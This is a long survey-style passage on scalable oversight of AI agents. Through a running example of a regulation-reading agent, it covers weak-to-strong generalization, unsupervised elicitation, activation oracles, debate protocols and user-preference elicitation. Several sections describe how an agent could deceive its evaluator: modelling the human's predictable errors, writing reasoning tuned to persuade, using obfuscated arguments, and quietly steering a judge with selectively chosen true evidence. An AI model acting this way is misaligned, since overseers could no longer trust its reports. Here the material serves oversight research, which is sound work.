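If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. An operator who never follows cross-references, for example, makes predictable mistakes. Random mistakes, such as sometimes clicking the wrong button, do less harm because the agent cannot predict them and may still do best by being honest.

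The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels all the code in the training set correctly but would miss subtle flaws in harder code. An agent that predicts whether code is correct and an agent that predicts the engineer's opinion behave identically in training. If the training method does not favor one agent over another that performs equally well, it may produce either.

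The title is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. Such training may still produce one, and the theorem does not rule out methods that select agents by what happens inside them. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the translation problem that Christiano and colleagues consider central.

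*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under several standards of oversight and telling it which one applies. Users then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. Since no ideal evaluator takes part in training, the model has to extrapolate from weaker ones, and more than one extrapolation may fit the training data.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

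In practice, a model trained on imperfect answers may not copy all the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some errors. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and compared it with a copy that they had trained on correct ones. Their measure was

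performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on the flawed labels and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25 per cent, but it rose to nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors and sometimes more than 40 per cent with supervisors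 closer to their own level.

The student recovered the least of the gap when it had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, usually about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20. This task is about people's preferences, which an operator can at least state for herself.

These gains don't contradict the theorem about predictable mistakes, which describes an agent that optimises its reward perfectly. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, a student trained plainly on the flawed labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover nothing. They saw signs of this on the preference task, where the student often improved at first and then got worse as it fitted the supervisor's errors when the gap between the two was large. Stopping training at the best moment recovered about 5 percentage points more, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

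Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging, but the supervisor was a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour so well that human errors will be easier to copy. They add that their models' training data included a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

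The experiments needed correct answers to train the supervisor and to measure the result. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be none for tasks that people cannot evaluate. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervising weak model must itself generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence. An operator who cannot tell which of her own answers are guesses would be a poor supervisor by that standard.

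### Training a model on its own consistent answers

Another approach is to leave out the supervisor altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of claims as true or false with no outside answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that fit together. The score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

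where the model itself supplies the probabilities and α sets the balance between the two parts. The penalty for contradictions stops the method from simply marking everything true.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions, which can mean changing earlier labels. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

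The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels | Source of the answers used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | Benchmark answers |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | Benchmark solutions, with an AI model checking the steps |
| More helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | Majority vote of four people |
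| Gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% | The authors' own statements |

The outside labels for the chatbot responses came from one person per example, while those for the other tasks were the correct answers. In the first three tasks, the researchers could score the model because people could do the task or agree on an answer. The blog task, guessing an author's gender from writing style, is closer to the operator's position because five annotators were right only about 60 per cent of the time. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had said about themselves. This result shows that a model can bring out an ability its supervisors lack, but the task is very different from interpreting a regulation.

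Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model, which is another AI model, scored both assistants.

The method fails when the right answer depends on a person's private preferences. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Checking for consistency is likewise no substitute for asking the solvent maker whether she cares more about cost or speed. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, adds that the method does not work with long inputs because it has to show the model many examples at once, so a 900-page regulation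 would be an obstacle.

### When consistent answers are not true

Answers can be consistent with one another and still reflect something other than the truth. Christiano and colleagues had already considered rewarding reporters for consistency, and objected that a dishonest reporter could learn to pass any checks people were able to apply.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made a similar point about an earlier method. That method looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores. They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition as well as knowledge does. In their experiments, the method found whichever feature was most prominent, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with the claim. Wen and colleagues say that their own method deals with this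 problem by requiring labels to predict one another. It beat the earlier method by 10 to 28 percentage points on the three tasks where they report both.

The problem remains, though. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy, and they built harder ones. They tested several unsupervised methods, including one related to ICM that uses less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested training on easy questions with known answers, which is the obvious approach to the vault.

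In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two, picked at random. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Some further tests used training sets of computer commands in which 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe, and others mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer.

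No method reliably did well on any of these challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are far weaker than current ones, and the models gave their verdicts without written reasoning. But the challenges resemble ordinary use, where most of an agent's readings may be right, some questions may have no clear answer, and the operator's opinion is often in the prompt. An unsupervised method that picked up the operator's opinion would have found the human simulator again.

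*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that searching for coherent answers amounts to preferring those that are shortest to describe, given what the model learned from its original training data. This resembles the penalty for complexity and raises the same doubt, that what people would believe may be shorter to describe than what is true. Repeating the process can add to the risk. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a model that judges its own work can adapt to its own errors until it marks every answer correct.

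### Asking a second model to read the agent's internal states

A model's *activations* are the numbers it calculates between receiving a text and producing an answer. In a technique called LatentQA, researchers train a second model to take these numbers as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with extra training. The solvent maker could ask an oracle what the agent's activations contain about the exemption, instead of asking the agent whether the exemption applies.

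Karvonen and colleagues tested the idea on models that had learned particular facts or harmful tendencies through further training. The oracles could recover this information even when it did not appear in the text the model was reading, and even though they had never been trained on activations from a model altered in this way. The researchers could score the oracles' answers because they knew what the models had learned from the further training, but nobody has a similar answer key for what an agent has concluded about a difficult regulation.

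An oracle's success is also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. The oracle could recover the exemption clause and give its own reading instead of reporting the agent's. The paper proposes better training conversations and the use of activations from several layers of the model, but says these changes would probably solve only part of the problem.

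An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training. The agent may therefore have represented doubt about the exemption even if an oracle finds no sign of it.

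The impossibility theorem covers training on behaviour alone, so it does not apply to these methods, which use internal states. Using internal states does not resolve the problem Christiano and colleagues raised, because their reporter also had access to the predictor's calculations and could still become a human simulator.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these are easier to read than activations. If the solvent maker's agent wrote in these steps that page 612 might exclude solvents but told her she was covered, anyone who read them would have a reason to stop the agent.

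But the steps may leave things out. A model can reach a verdict without writing any reasoning, as the models that Canavan and colleagues tested did. If developers rewarded steps that people found convincing, the agent would again have the human simulator's incentive, this time to write the reasoning that a person would expect.

An operator can therefore give more weight to a doubt in the written steps than to the absence of one. She also has to recognise the doubt, and a note that "the carve-out in Annex IV may be conjunctive" would mean little to someone who had read only the press summary.

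## What debate theory says about checking a text the judge has not read

If an operator cannot check an agent's reading or be sure that the agent reports it honestly, a second agent that attacks the reading might help. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a *judge*, the person or weaker model that decides which of them is right. Theorists have worked out when a judge can and cannot reach the correct verdict on a text she has not read.

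### Interactive proofs

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Nobody knows a practical way to factor certain 600-digit numbers, but anyone who can multiply can check two proposed factors.

In an *interactive proof*, the checker, called the *verifier*, also asks questions. A powerful *prover*, whom the verifier does not trust, tries to convince the limited verifier that a claim is true. Suppose a woman tells her colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, he can be almost certain that the colours differ.

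In such a proof, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim (*completeness*), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one (*soundness*).

Some interactive proofs verify far harder claims, but they rely on the exact rules of the computation in dispute. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) think this approach is implausible for human judgement, because it would need something like the code that produces the judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives proofs that use a single prover, without the opponent that debate adds, for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong.

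### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems on the verdicts, after which a system could answer questions without a debate each time. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may hold for only some questions.

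It holds for the simplest dispute about the solvent maker's regulation. The agent claims that no clause voids the exemption. The owner would have to read 900 pages to confirm this, but an opponent can refute it by quoting the one clause on page 612 that excludes solvents. The agent might reply with a definition on page 14 that limits "solvents" to products containing benzene, and the owner's product contains none. The opponent might then quote an amendment that removed the limit.

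The owner reads only a few lines at each turn. She should not stop as soon as she feels sure, because she would have felt sure after page 612 and again after page 14. Irving and colleagues would end the debate when one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything else that bears on the exemption. That line is still evidence about the whole dispute if both sides choose their best replies, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two strong Go players is better by watching one game between them.

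Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, to show what the opponent adds. They model the judge as an efficient algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

| Help the judge receives | Questions she can settle | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those she can answer herself | P |
| One system offers evidence | Those whose evidence she can check | NP |
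| An opponent replies once | Those where some evidence survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| The two sides alternate for many rounds | Any that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory | PSPACE |

"Moderate" and "many" here mean amounts that grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues treat the table as an analogy because real debaters have limited computing power and people are not algorithms.

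### Halving a dispute until one line is left

An opponent can refute the claim that no clause voids the exemption by quoting one that does, but can't refute a count with a quotation. If the agent reports that 212 of the regulation's 36,000 lines impose a duty on solvent makers, and the opponent disputes that number, no single line proves either of them right.

Irving and colleagues solve this kind of problem by repeated splitting, using the example of counting the primes below some limit. In the solvent case, the agent would state a count for each half of the regulation, say 120 and 92, and the owner would check that they add up to 212. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The opponent picks a half to dispute, the agent splits that half in the same way, and so on. Since 2^16 is 65,536, which is more than the regulation's 36,000 lines, they reach a single line in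 at most 16 steps. The owner checks one addition at each step, then reads only that line and decides whether it imposes a duty on solvent makers.

A summary can be split like this if everyone agrees on a rule for combining the summaries of two halves. For example, the longest deadline in the regulation is the longer of the longest deadlines in its two halves.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge needs to inspect. If the answer depends on every one of n bits of input, she must inspect at least log₂ n bits. If a computation with s elementary steps can produce the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a million-bit input, the judge would need only about 20 bits.

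Their method is *cross-examination*. One debater writes out every step of the computation, and the other points to a wrong step. The judge reads which step it is and checks its output against its two inputs. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it counts the bits the judge reads, not the effort of understanding them.

### What the judge and the opponent must be able to do

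The opponent has to find the flaw. If it overlooks page 612, the agent's misreading goes unchallenged, and the owner may take the opponent's silence as reassurance. Irving and colleagues want the two sides to be about equally strong, which developers can arrange by having one model play both. But copies of one model may misread the same clause.

The judge must be able to trust what the debaters show her. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. The owner can look up page 612 herself, so she would soon catch a false quotation. In an early test, debaters could reveal the pixels of a handwritten digit but not alter them. A simple image classifier picked the right digit 88.9 per cent of the time from six pixels the debaters chose, compared with 59.4 per cent from six random pixels.

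She also has to understand the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One side must say which lemma contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows from there to a single inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without knowing the terms in it. Similarly, if both sides agree that Class B substances lose the exemption and that the owner's solvent is in Class B, she can conclude that the solvent loses the exemption without knowing what Class B is. If they disagree about whether the solvent is in Class B, she needs to know what the term means. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about whether real people could judge such debates.

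People also tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe. The owner read in the press summary that small firms were exempt, so she may dismiss a correct quotation from page 612 as a technicality.

### Readings that depend on the whole text

Splitting works when the parts can be combined with simple operations such as addition. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether splitting works in general, because many judgements require weighing several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows only one.

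Suppose the regulation exempts firms that serve "primarily local" customers but never defines the phrase. The agent concludes from the preamble, the worked examples and the penalties that the drafters meant to spare firms like the owner's, and the opponent disagrees. They could keep splitting the regulation in half, but a worked example on page 80 may matter only because of a penalty on page 590, and they have no agreed rule for combining judgements about the two halves. After 16 steps the owner would be looking at a single line. Nobody would dispute its wording, but it would not settle what the drafters meant.

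An agent can also build an unlikely reading from choices that are each reasonable. Irving and colleagues describe this problem for simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can pick random events that are individually plausible but lead to an extremely improbable result. An agent that interprets vague wording has similar freedom. Suppose its reading depends on taking 20 ambiguous phrases in the sense that favours the exemption. If each choice independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. The opponent cannot show that any single choice is unreasonable. It could present another plausible set of choices that leads to the opposite conclusion, but a dishonest opponent could do the same against a sound reading.

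### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters were evasive and shifted the meaning of their words, and changes to the rules dealt with these tactics. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which a few steps out of a great many are wrong and neither side knows which.

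Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. An honest debater can prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and discount the argument.

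The physics questions in their experiments were harder to deal with. A dishonest debater would look for a related subclaim that was probably true if his answer was right and had about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it was wrong. He would assert it in support of his answer, then look for another. If his answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, so he has almost certainly said something false, but he doesn't know which subclaims are false.

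An honest opponent of a flawed argument can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge hears the same exchange. Sampling the steps does not help her much, because if one of 1,000 steps is wrong and she checks 20 at random, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped, the two sides differed by at most four percentage points on any of the final steps, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side.

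Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. This excludes much of what experts know, because an expert may be justifiably confident for reasons she could not turn into steps a layperson can check.

A computer can search 36,000 lines, so the clause on page 612 does not raise this problem. The search would be much harder if the exemption failed only because of three provisions combined, since a regulation with 5,000 provisions has about 21 billion groups of three. An opponent that had seen many similar cases might correctly doubt the exemption but be unable to say which provisions defeat it.

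*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. An honest debater can then win with limited computing power. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an argument written this way may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short.

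### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down the same way. A person judges the last subclaim. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimate was, provided the prover correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low.

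Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The estimator could defeat a sound argument in the same way, by doubting every part of it a little. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*. Take any pattern of errors in which each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

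chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

The smallest ρ for which this holds measures how sensitive the conclusion is to its parts.

| Claim | Errors that would overturn it | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do | 17 of the 66 | About 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do | Any 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| None of 36,000 lines voids the exemption | Any 1 of the 36,000 | 36,000 |

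An honest prover wins if it can find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. If it can't, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. Unstable arguments therefore make the method less useful but not less safe, because the judge will reject some correct readings. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

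Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that pieces of evidence that each look reliable may share a blind spot and all fail together. The corrected definition allows for this because it covers every joint pattern of errors. It does not cover a blind spot that the judge also has. The theorems assume her answers are correct, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate assumption.

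In Li and colleagues' protocol, the prover states which subclaims are true, and the opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. If the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when in fact most do not, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so a random choice finds one about a quarter of the time. Ten such choices would find one about 94 per cent of the time. If each subclaim has to be broken down again, the chances multiply. With d levels, one run catches a false claim with a probability of at least

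1 ÷ ρ^d,

which for ρ = 4 and three levels is 1 in 64.

The opponent needs to understand how the argument fits together but not which parts are false. This protocol's guarantee holds for each question, whereas that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

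Brown-Cohen and colleagues list legal arguments among those likely to be stable. That may hold for a case built on many pieces of testimony, but an exemption with a list of conditions fails if any one of them is not met. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the solvent maker's agent would lose for claiming that none of 36,000 lines voids the exemption, even if the claim were true. The owner still needs to check that claim with an opponent that can find a voiding clause, or with a formal proof checker, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for mathematical subclaims.

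### Steering a judge with true evidence

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, distinguish a debater's *task objective*, such as winning, from a *latent objective*, which is to produce some other effect. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody challenges that suggestion, because the debate is about whether the bridge is unsafe, not why.

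Their model is a debate about a computation with random steps. At each step, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the opponent may challenge the report. The debater has a hidden message, either +1 or −1, and shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up for +1 and down for −1.

If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to errors, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. Every report is accurate enough to withstand a challenge, but the small shifts add up, so the information the judge receives about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it levels off.

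The smallest value of d in the model is 150, which makes Δ less than 1/2,400. Δ² times the number of steps then reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, so the theorem has little bearing on a debate of a dozen exchanges. Another of Holland and colleagues' examples is closer to ordinary use. A system has to find any valid entry in a list, and a hidden fact determines whether three-quarters of the valid entries are in the first half or the second. Whatever entry it returns is correct, but the half it comes from shifts the odds on the hidden fact by a factor of three.

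The model measures how much information reaches the judge, not whether she notices it or comes to believe something false. So it shows that a debater has room to influence her, but not that the debater would succeed. If ten clauses void the exemption, an agent that wants the solvent maker to drop the product could quote the one about prison sentences, while another agent might quote the one about labels. Both would be right about the exemption, but whether she wants to drop the product could depend on which clause she saw.

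Barnes and Christiano had encountered a related tactic, in which every statement is true but together they suggest the wrong answer. They let the opponent dispute whether the statements support the answer, but that would not help in the bridge case, where the answer is correct. Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds, which catches a steady shift of 1/(d√W) or more. A debater who keeps making such a shift wins less than 1 per cent of the time, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. But the check catches shifts that the theorem showed to be safe for the debater only if W exceeds 256, and a longer window means more work for the judge.

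### Choosing between two challenged readings

When her agent asks "Shall I proceed?", the solvent maker's answer depends on what she already knows about the regulation, which is very little. If an opponent has first challenged the agent's reading, her answer also depends on what the opponent found, so a yes can be evidence that the reading is correct even though she has not read the text.

The table shows how much evidence it is under illustrative assumptions. The agent's readings are right 90 per cent of the time, and the opponent challenges all of them. In the first two rows, the owner accepts 90 per cent of the challenges that identify a real flaw and 5 per cent of the rest.

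| | Right readings approved | Wrong readings approved | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance that an approved reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent finds 80% of flaws | 95% | 27% | 3.5 | 97% |
| Opponent finds 20% of flaws | 95% | 78% | 1.2 | 92% |
| Owner cannot follow the quotations and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 90% |

In the last row, the debate does harm because it blocks half of the correct readings without making the approved ones more reliable. Experiments have measured how often human and AI judges do better than this.

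The owner also can no longer agree by default, because she has to reject one of two readings. She may still pick the one that lets her take the cheap route. A narrower question, such as whether the clause on page 612 covers her product, leaves less room for that preference, and she may be able to answer it from her own formula. If both agents give the same reading, she has no dispute to settle, and their agreement may only mean that both missed the clause, since they are copies of one model.

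## Experiments on drawing out what users leave unsaid

The solvent maker is the authority on what she wants, so she can answer without a debate when her agent asks whether she cares more about cost or speed. Researchers have run many experiments on questions of this kind. They typically hide part of what a user wants, let an agent ask about it, and measure how much the agent recovers. Agents that ask good questions usually recover more than agents that guess, but most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a language model plays the user.

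### Early work

In 2023 Belinda Li and three co-authors described *generative elicitation*, in which a language model interviews a person in ordinary language or makes up examples for her to judge, instead of relying on the instructions she thought to write.

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Intention-in-Interaction, with more than 1,300 tasks that annotators had marked as clear or vague. For each vague task, the annotators listed the missing details, rated their importance from 1 to 3 and suggested possible answers. A request to find the best yoga class "in my city", for example, leaves out the city (rated 3) and what counts as best (rated 2). Qian and colleagues also trained a small model to question users before an agent starts work. In the training conversations, one copy of GPT-4 played the user and another played the assistant. The trained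 model correctly judged whether a task was vague in over 85 per cent of cases, and recovered over 70 per cent of the most important missing details.

### A tree of closed questions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies elicitation to people who want a website but are not software experts. The user makes a short request, such as "build a recipe-sharing platform", and a model writes a requirements document listing what the site should do. The paper mainly scores this document, because reviewing a whole codebase takes expertise and coding errors would make it harder to see where the model misunderstood the user.

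The agent first turns the request into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as security), business rules and user experience. It then works through the smallest branches one at a time, asking closed questions that the user answers by choosing or ranking options. She can also say that she doesn't care, or that she doesn't know because the matter is beyond her understanding. The agent adds her answers to a running record of her preferences and revises the rest of the tree before it asks anything else.

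Offering a "don't know" answer is better than asking "Shall I proceed?", which gives the solvent maker no easy way to say she cannot judge the exemption.

To create hidden wishes, the researchers worked backwards from existing websites. They collected each site's components, had language models write a requirements document from them, and split the document into single requirements. The score is

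alignment score = hidden requirements that the agent's document satisfies ÷ all hidden requirements.

If the agent's document satisfies 30 of 50 hidden requirements, it scores 0.6. There were 37 test cases. One language model scored the documents, and another, DeepSeek-R1, played the user and had access to the hidden document.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Question tree |
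|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54 per cent is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the question tree. Compared with asking nothing, the question tree raised Gemini's score by 0.090 and Claude's by only 0.021. Ordinary conversation gave both models worse results than asking nothing, so badly chosen questions can do harm even when the user has all the answers.

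Claude Opus 4.5 then built websites from documents written either with the question tree or without any questions. When the same model judged the sites, the score was 0.338 without questions and 0.656 with the tree. Human judges, who scored only sites that could be deployed, saw a smaller rise, from 0.453 to 0.520. The model and the human judges may not have scored the same sites, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Still, a model's scores for sites it built itself are weak evidence.

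The only real user was one hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 from requirements that the researchers supplied. The scores rose as this person answered more questions. In one case, the site had to monitor how fast web pages load around the world. The agent asked about alerts and coverage, and which of several technical measures should define "slow". The user replied, "Don't understand." The agent simplified its questions and marked one option in each as recommended. The user accepted the recommendations on alerts and the meaning of "slow", but chose basic global coverage instead of the recommended option.

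The choice of coverage seems to reflect what the user wants. The answer about "slow" handed the decision back to the agent, so it would be a mistake to read it later as the user's preference.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask questions that drew fewer "don't care" answers. This raised its average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on the hidden requirements raised it to 0.559. The paper compares the first result to weak-to-strong generalization, though the gain is small.

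The paper warns that the running record may amplify an early misunderstanding. It also excludes safety-critical uses, which need expert oversight. Deciding whether a firm may lawfully sell a chemical is closer to those uses than to designing a recipe site.

### Facts that only the operator knows

An operator may also leave out facts about her own situation. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built Ask2Decide, a benchmark based on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. The operator has notes on facts missing from the records, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. She is the authority on these facts, as the solvent maker is on what goes into her product.

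The benchmark gives each missing fact a value. A plan has a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out. For any other plan, the loss is the gap between its result and the best achievable result, divided by the best achievable result and capped at 1. The *regret* of not knowing a fact is

the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

An agent that has not asked about a fact must commit to one plan for both possibilities, and its regret is the worst-case loss of its safest plan. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but does not change the best blend, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and an agent that knows everything else has a regret of 0.093 if it does not know this price. Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a fact that sounds just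 as important but has a regret of zero. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's deadline is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

Tang and colleagues tested four models. When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, between 5 and 28 per cent of each model's first plans could not be carried out. When the models had to ask for facts, the figure was between 58 and 98 per cent. One model asked almost nothing. Before their first plan, the other three learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. This slight preference for useful facts disappeared on 17 of the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37 per cent of the useful facts and 39 per cent of the twins.

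The operators in these tests answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" A helpful dispatcher might have answered that question by mentioning the deadline. But the solvent maker may not know which details of her business affect the exemption, and if she doesn't, the agent has to ask about those details specifically.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. The participants' answers were terse, with a median length of 15 characters. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for an uncalibrated simulated user, a language model given only the notes and the rules for answering. An agent that has practised on such a simulator may expect a refusal to come with an explanation.

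### Requirements the agent should find for itself

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents, without asking, respect wishes so ordinary that a user would not expect to have to mention them. For example, a user who tells an agent to delete old documents to free up space might assume that it will spare active projects and files that have no backup. Another who asks it to forward an email thread to a new supplier might assume that it will first remove internal comments on pricing.

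The agent works in a simulated world based on the actions available on an iPhone. A language model generates the result of each action, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent cannot question a user, but it can find the information it needs in the simulated world, for example by checking the backup status before it deletes anything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of 205 scenarios. That model is no longer current. The figure also does not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

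In these scenarios, what the user wants done depends on the material. She wants to keep files that have no backup, but which files those are is a fact about the phone, so asking her would be a poor substitute for checking it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, which sends doubts about goals to the user and doubts about facts to a verifier, gives an idea of the proportions. It classified 19,022 events from a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline. The information concerned the world, such as company policy or the state of a booking, in 89.1 per cent of the events, and something on the user's side in the other 10.9 per cent.

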